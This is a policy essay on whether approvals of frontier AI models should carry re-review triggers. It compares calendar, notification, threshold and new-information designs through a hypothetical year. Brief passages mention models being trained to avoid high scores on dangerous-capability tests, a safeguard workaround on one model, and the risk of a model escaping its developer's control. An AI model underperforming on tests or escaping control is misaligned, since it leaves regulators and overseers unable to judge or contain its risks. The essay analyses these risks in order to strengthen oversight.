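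Skilled people and time are harder to find. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers can finish mostly automated comparisons within days. More detailed tests of a model close to a danger threshold take a few days to a couple of weeks. Studies in which novices attempt a dangerous procedure with and without a model's help are so expensive that developers may not be able to repeat them for every model.

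Outside evaluators get less time than they need. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. If a developer released an update every month and each one needed a full four-week evaluation, the evaluators would be working almost continuously. The developer might also change the model during an evaluation, so the results would apply to a version that nobody uses. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity can delay its measurements or lead it to skip a release.

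A lighter review can build on an earlier assessment. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it started from its previous finding that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain serious risks. METR checked that nothing important to those risks had changed in the model's design, its training incentives or what it could access. It also estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A review trigger set at 24 hours would clearly not have been met. Uncertainty matters much less when a model is far from the threshold, so a regulator could save its longest and most expensive tests for models that come close.

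## Should approvals of frontier AI models carry re-review triggers?

A re-review trigger determines when an authority must spend scarce testing time on a model it has already cleared. No Western authority issues formal approvals yet, so the debate is mostly about proposals. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory vetting before release and continuous evaluation afterwards. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, contains an explicit trigger. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release and again before deploying it with substantial modifications.

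### The argument and its premises

The case for triggers runs as follows:

1. An approval rests on evidence about what a model can do.
2. After approval, the model may gain abilities, or people may discover abilities that the evidence missed.
3. The approval then rests on evidence that no longer holds, so the authority should look again.

One objection to re-review triggers is that officials do not always base their decisions on evidence. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards. Sexton points out that officials had not evaluated the model systematically or found it riskier than its rivals, and that they did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities. They later lifted the restriction without explaining what had changed. A trigger could not have worked well here, because nobody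 had published the conditions under which the model was acceptable. An approval should therefore state which version the authority examined, what the tests found and which assumptions the decision depends on.

The evidence also has to concern the model that people use. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one the company had tested. For example, OpenAI reported GPT-5's results under the names of two model families, but developers use dated versions, and OpenAI did not specify which of these it had tested. Companies could fix this by labelling each version with a code calculated from its contents, as the hosting company Replicate does, so that an evaluator can later check that nothing has changed.

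Better tools, larger computing budgets and new discoveries can all make a model more capable even if its weights never change. Freezing the model, by approving one exact version and requiring a new approval for the next, would therefore not rule out changes in its abilities. It would also be a large departure from present practice. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while it changed the underlying model across ten documented releases.

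A gain in ability does not always undermine an approval. If a model could complete 2% of difficult cyberattacks when the authority approved it and can now complete 4%, the original reasons may still be good enough. This is a good reason to tie a re-review trigger to the assumptions behind the approval, so that small gains within the safety margin do not set it off. Google DeepMind accepts in its safety framework that a material change in capability may undermine its reasons for treating a model's risks as acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that passage but gives the company only 10% for evaluation frequency, partly because the company refers to a "safety buffer" without saying how large it is. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much improvement the company's reasoning allows for.

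Even if the evidence no longer holds, it does not automatically follow that the authority should act. FERC lets dams run for decades on old evidence because their owners need stable terms. The argument for triggers also needs a judgement that looking again is worth the cost. Suppose a review costs the developer and the authority $5 million in all and would prevent half of the cases of serious harm. Against possible damage of $1 billion, it is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 1%:

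$5 million ÷ (0.5 × $1 billion) = 1%

Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely. But a correction to a model's tone would hardly affect it, while a large jump in hacking ability might push it well above 1%.

### Too many updates for too few evaluators

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on government agencies that use AI to make decisions, warns that requiring full procedure for every minor adjustment would freeze deployment. It proposes a lighter process for material changes, in which the agency updates its records, gives notice and explains the expected effect.

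The same concern applies to evaluators of frontier models. Suppose five developers each release an update every month, and each update takes one team twenty working days to evaluate. The 60 updates would take 1,200 team-days a year, the work of more than five full-time teams. If every update first went through a one-day screening test and only ten needed a full evaluation, the total would fall to 260 team-days, the work of a little over one team.

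Several designs already vary the amount of work. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers run lighter evaluations at suitable points during development and a full risk assessment before release, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger:

- A large gain in ability, a marked change in what the model refuses to do, or a new dangerous ability would require a full evaluation.
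- A measurable drift in behaviour would require the developer to update its documentation.
- A change to the surrounding system, such as its instructions, tools or computing budget, would require an entry in a log within a set time.

Any of these could still fail for lack of funding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, has about $15 million. Sexton considers this far too little for systematic assessment and wants at least $100 million a year.

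### Delayed fixes and divided changes

If every change had to wait for a review, a developer that found a new jailbreak might have to leave it open for weeks. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approving frontier models in much the same way as aircraft. The developer would notify the regulator when it planned further training to fix a safety problem, but would generally not have to withdraw the model or wait for permission. The regulator would repeat a sample of its tests while people continued to use the model, because a change described as a fix could do harm by accident or by design.

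Developers might also split a change into parts to stay below a threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered some models made by fine-tuning a model it already covered. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports that the final version set the line at 3 × 10^25 computing operations and a cost of more than $10 million. A developer that trained a model in two rounds of 2 × 10^25 operations would have exceeded the computing limit only if the authority added the rounds together. Adding them together solves that problem, but De Mooy (2026) points out in a Tech Policy Press article, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, that inexpensive further training can increase a model's ability without coming near such a limit. She would use computation only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities and for material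 changes after the original training.

If a threshold is based on test results, developers may be tempted instead to train a model to avoid a high score, or to improve abilities that the tests do not cover. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use unpublished tests, but concede that this would not eliminate the problem.

A re-review trigger set in law would be harder for a company to drop than one it wrote itself. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, records one developer's commitment to review models periodically or "whenever major performance improvements are made". The developer later replaced the performance criterion and acknowledged the change in a press release.

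### Political misuse

Giving officials more freedom to reopen an approval makes it easier for them to use that power to punish a company. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the administration has already taken control over model releases without authority from Congress. It gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. It also warns that officials could demand changes to a model's answers in return for permission to release it.

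People who accept government oversight have made similar criticisms. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need oversight, but calls the Fable 5 decision arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The article also objects that the government acted after release, when customers already depended on the model.

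Published triggers would reduce this risk if they limited when officials could act, but a clause that let officials reopen an approval whenever they liked would increase it. Sexton also considers using licensed private auditors to limit White House involvement, but warns that auditors paid by developers could become rubber stamps. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would still decide whether to restrict a model.

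Critics disagree about how much protection the developer needs. The Center for American Progress suggests the president may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic's draft federal bill would give the developer more protection. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

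Requiring a judge's approval before officials restrict a model would make it harder to punish a company for political reasons, but it could delay action in an emergency. Letting officials impose a short restriction first, then making them justify it in court within days, seems a better compromise. The law would need to set a deadline for that hearing, because a popular model can lose many of its customers while the case is pending.

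### Models that nobody can recall

A trigger has much less effect once a developer has published a model's weights. The authority can order the developer to stop distributing them and tell hosting companies to remove the model, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded. Abraham and Bucknall accept that their proposal works best for models that the provider hosts itself. The Center for American Progress wants its proposed safeguards, such as disclosure and court review, to also apply when officials restrict open models.

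A re-review can still be useful after a developer publishes a model's weights. If evaluators find a dangerous ability in an open model, they can warn the people who defend computer networks and block the release of the next version. But the main decision has to come before publication. Evaluators would need to fine-tune the model and give it strong tools before then, because outsiders will do both later. A developer could also offer the model through its own service for several months before publishing the weights, which would give people time to discover the model's abilities while the developer could still withdraw it.

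### Should there be approvals at all?

Some people reject approval altogether. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord he signed with technology executives in September relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants a single national standard instead of separate state laws. Its president, Matt Schruers, has warned that overly restrictive rules "not calibrated for risk" could invite legal challenges, according to Broadband Breakfast.

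The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate doesn't measure the cost of reviewing frontier models, so it provides little evidence against triggers. Opponents have a better argument, which is that existing regulators are slow. Sexton, who supports vetting, concedes that bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while developers release new models every few months.

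Supporters answer that the United States already has a form of approval, since officials have shown they can force a model off the market. Sexton sees the practical choice as one between improvised control and a predictable process. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. Senate negotiators appear to have accepted the need for some control. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that their draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

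Triggers could even make approval less burdensome. An authority that cannot reopen its decision has to demand a wide safety margin at the start, in case the model improves later. With the power to reopen it, the authority can approve a model sooner and on less evidence, much as FERC licensed the Wisconsin dams without first deciding whether they would need fishways. Opponents of licensing will reply that an authority might demand both the wide margin and the trigger, and this argument does not rule that out.

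### One model under four designs

A hypothetical example shows how the main designs for re-review triggers differ. An authority approves a model on 1 January, when the model can complete 20% of a set of difficult cyberattacks. The approval requires the authority to reconsider the model's safeguards each time that figure passes 30%, 40% or 50%.

| Date | Event | Success rate people can achieve | Does the authority need to look again? |
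|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | The developer corrects the model's tone | 20% | No |
| 15 March | It trains the model further in programming | 27% | No |
| 20 April | It closes a way around the safeguards | 27% | No |
| 1 June | It adds more training in programming | 33% | Yes |
| 10 August | It adds tools and a larger computing budget | 45% | Yes |
| 5 October | Researchers publish a better way to direct the unchanged model | 56% | Yes |
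| 15 November | The developer moves the model to faster computers | 56% | No |

*A fixed calendar.* The authority reviews the model on 30 June and 31 December, using the best methods known at the time. It learns of the June gain 29 days late, the August gain 143 days late and the October discovery 87 days late. The developer never has to wait for permission, and each review finds something new. But the developer could have scheduled the August change for 1 July, leaving it unreviewed for almost six months.

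*Developer notification.* The developer must notify the authority of any substantial modification and wait 30 days before releasing it. The developer reports the April fix because it changes which requests the model refuses, and this delays a useful safety improvement by a month. It doesn't report the June gain of six percentage points, because it compares each version with the last one and so treats the gain as minor. The authority learns of that gain 70 days late, when it reviews the new tools that the developer reports in August. The authority misses the October discovery because nobody modifies the model that month.

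*A measured threshold.* The developer runs the authority's 200-task test on every new set of weights, with the tools and computing budget used for the original approval. A score above the next threshold starts a 30-day review before release. The March version scores 31% by luck and is held for an unnecessary review. On a test of this size, a model with a true rate of 27% would score above 30% about 15% of the time. The June version scores 33%, and its review is warranted. The test misses the August change because the weights are the same, and the October discovery because the old method cannot reveal it.

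Under *review on new information*, the authority can start a review whenever new information casts doubt on the approval, and the model stays in use during the review. The authority investigates the February update after alarming press reports and finds nothing. Security companies notice the June improvement after six weeks, so the next review starts 44 days late. The authority reacts to the August announcement and the October research within a week each. This design looks best here, but only because people noticed the changes and the authority acted.

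| Design | Important changes missed | Needless reviews | How late the authority starts | Time updates wait | Room for evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | None by the end of the year | None | 29, 143 and 87 days | None | Release a change just after a review |
| Developer notification | October | April | 70 days for June, on time for August | 60 days, including the safety fix | Call a change minor, or divide it |
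| Measured threshold | August and October | March | On time for June | 60 days | Train for the test, or improve the model in ways it does not measure |
| Review on new information | None | February | 44, 7 and 7 days | None | Keep quiet about changes |

How well each design works depends on the events. In a year with several rounds of training and no new tools or discoveries, the measured threshold would have caught everything before release. Review on new information would do worse if developers disclosed less. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of the nine companies flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. If nobody outside had noticed the June gain, the authority would have learned of it only after the August announcement, 77 days late. An authority may also receive a request and do nothing, as when FERC delayed for more than six years over one petition.

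Combining the designs makes sense because they miss different things. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating an update in the configuration that the developer will deploy, including its tools, memory and procedures. A measured test that covered the whole product in this way would have caught both the June and August changes before release. The authority's own power would have covered the October discovery, and a six-monthly review would remain for changes that both missed. The drawback would be the needless reviews in February and March, which quick screening and a larger test could shorten or avoid.

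All four versions of the example begin with a released model, but a developer may use a more capable model internally before releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies can change internal systems continuously because no customers need a stable version, and that outsiders see few signs of these changes. A trigger based on release would miss them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends a new report when a system's means, motive or opportunity to cause harm has increased since the last one, or after a serious and unforeseen incident. The authority would still depend on the company to report such changes.

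### What happens once a review starts

A re-review should let evaluators test the whole product but let officials change only the conditions related to whatever triggered it. Evaluators need the wider access because the 737 MAX accidents showed the danger of examining changes one at a time. If a hacking result starts the review, for example, officials could change only the conditions related to hacking. They could not use the review to demand different political answers, which the Center for American Progress fears they would do.

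For a planned update, the obvious *interim status* is to keep the old version in use while the new one waits. This does not work when the trigger is a newly discovered ability, because the old version has it too. The authority could instead lower the computing budget, remove a tool or limit the riskiest uses to trusted customers. De Mooy notes that universities, health systems and banks now depend on frontier models and suffered when Anthropic's became unavailable without warning, so a complete shutdown should be the last resort.

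The law also has to settle what happens if the authority runs out of time. De Mooy wants a maximum review period, followed by release unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. The American AI Security Act allows release if the government misses its deadline of 30 days, which can be extended by another 30. These rules prevent officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed authority could let a dangerous update through without a decision. One compromise would be to release an update automatically at the deadline if it had passed the screening test, but only to trusted customers if it had crossed a danger threshold.

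An appeal is useful only if the developer knows the reasons for the decision. De Mooy recommends a written explanation of the evidence and the standard that omits secret details, a stated way to have the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. Sexton wants decisions to be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

*Pre-approved changes*, like those in the FDA's plans for medical software, would suit routine updates. The authority could approve tone corrections, moves to faster computers and most safety fixes in advance, provided each new version passed a comparison with both the approved version and the one in use. In the invented year, the April fix would then have avoided its 30-day wait. The plan should exclude new tools and larger computing budgets, because they can greatly increase what a model can do.

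### What carries over from price reopeners

*Thresholds* carry over well to AI approvals, especially if small changes are counted together. Ofwat lets a water company add several qualifying costs to reach its 10% threshold, and an AI authority could likewise count all capability gains since the original approval. A price regulator can set its threshold high and leave the company to absorb smaller losses, but an AI authority should set its threshold below the point of danger, since measurements are uncertain and a review takes time.

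*Windows* would help with planned updates. Ofgem accepts most applications in April and October, which lets it plan staffing. Evaluators could likewise accept major updates for review in set windows, perhaps four a year. If a dangerous ability came to light between windows, the authority would need to be able to act without waiting for the next one, as Ofgem can.

Deadlines matter more for AI models because the models have a short commercial life. A 30-day delay uses up about 8% of the life of a model that its developer replaces after a year, but less than 2% of a five-year price control. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports that the EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to send the AI Office an updated model report within five days of confirming the update.

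The main difference between price reviews and AI approvals is that a wrong price can be corrected with a refund. In the gas example, the power company kept paying the old price during six months of talks and then got $75 million back. Both sides could wait because a refund with interest would put them roughly where they should have been. A refund cannot undo deaths from a biological weapon or retrieve published weights. Where harms of this kind are possible, the new version should not be released until the review is finished, even if that sometimes delays a harmless product. Many other harms from AI, such as faulty software or a wrong invoice, can be corrected or compensated, so an authority could treat them in the more relaxed way that price regulation does.

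Price reopeners also usually involve two sides that can each calculate their losses. The people most at risk from an AI model may have no contract with its developer, like the landowners near the Panguna mine. A right to request a review would be of little use to them if they could not gather evidence for one, so they need researchers who can test models on their behalf. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies' terms of service restricted such testing or could discourage it, and they propose legal protection for outside testing done in good faith.

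Triggers can create a ratchet effect, because a developer that looks hard for hidden abilities in its models may face more reviews than one that looks less hard. The authority can reduce that penalty by requiring every developer to run the same minimum tests, and by being more lenient about abilities that developers report themselves than about those that outsiders find first.
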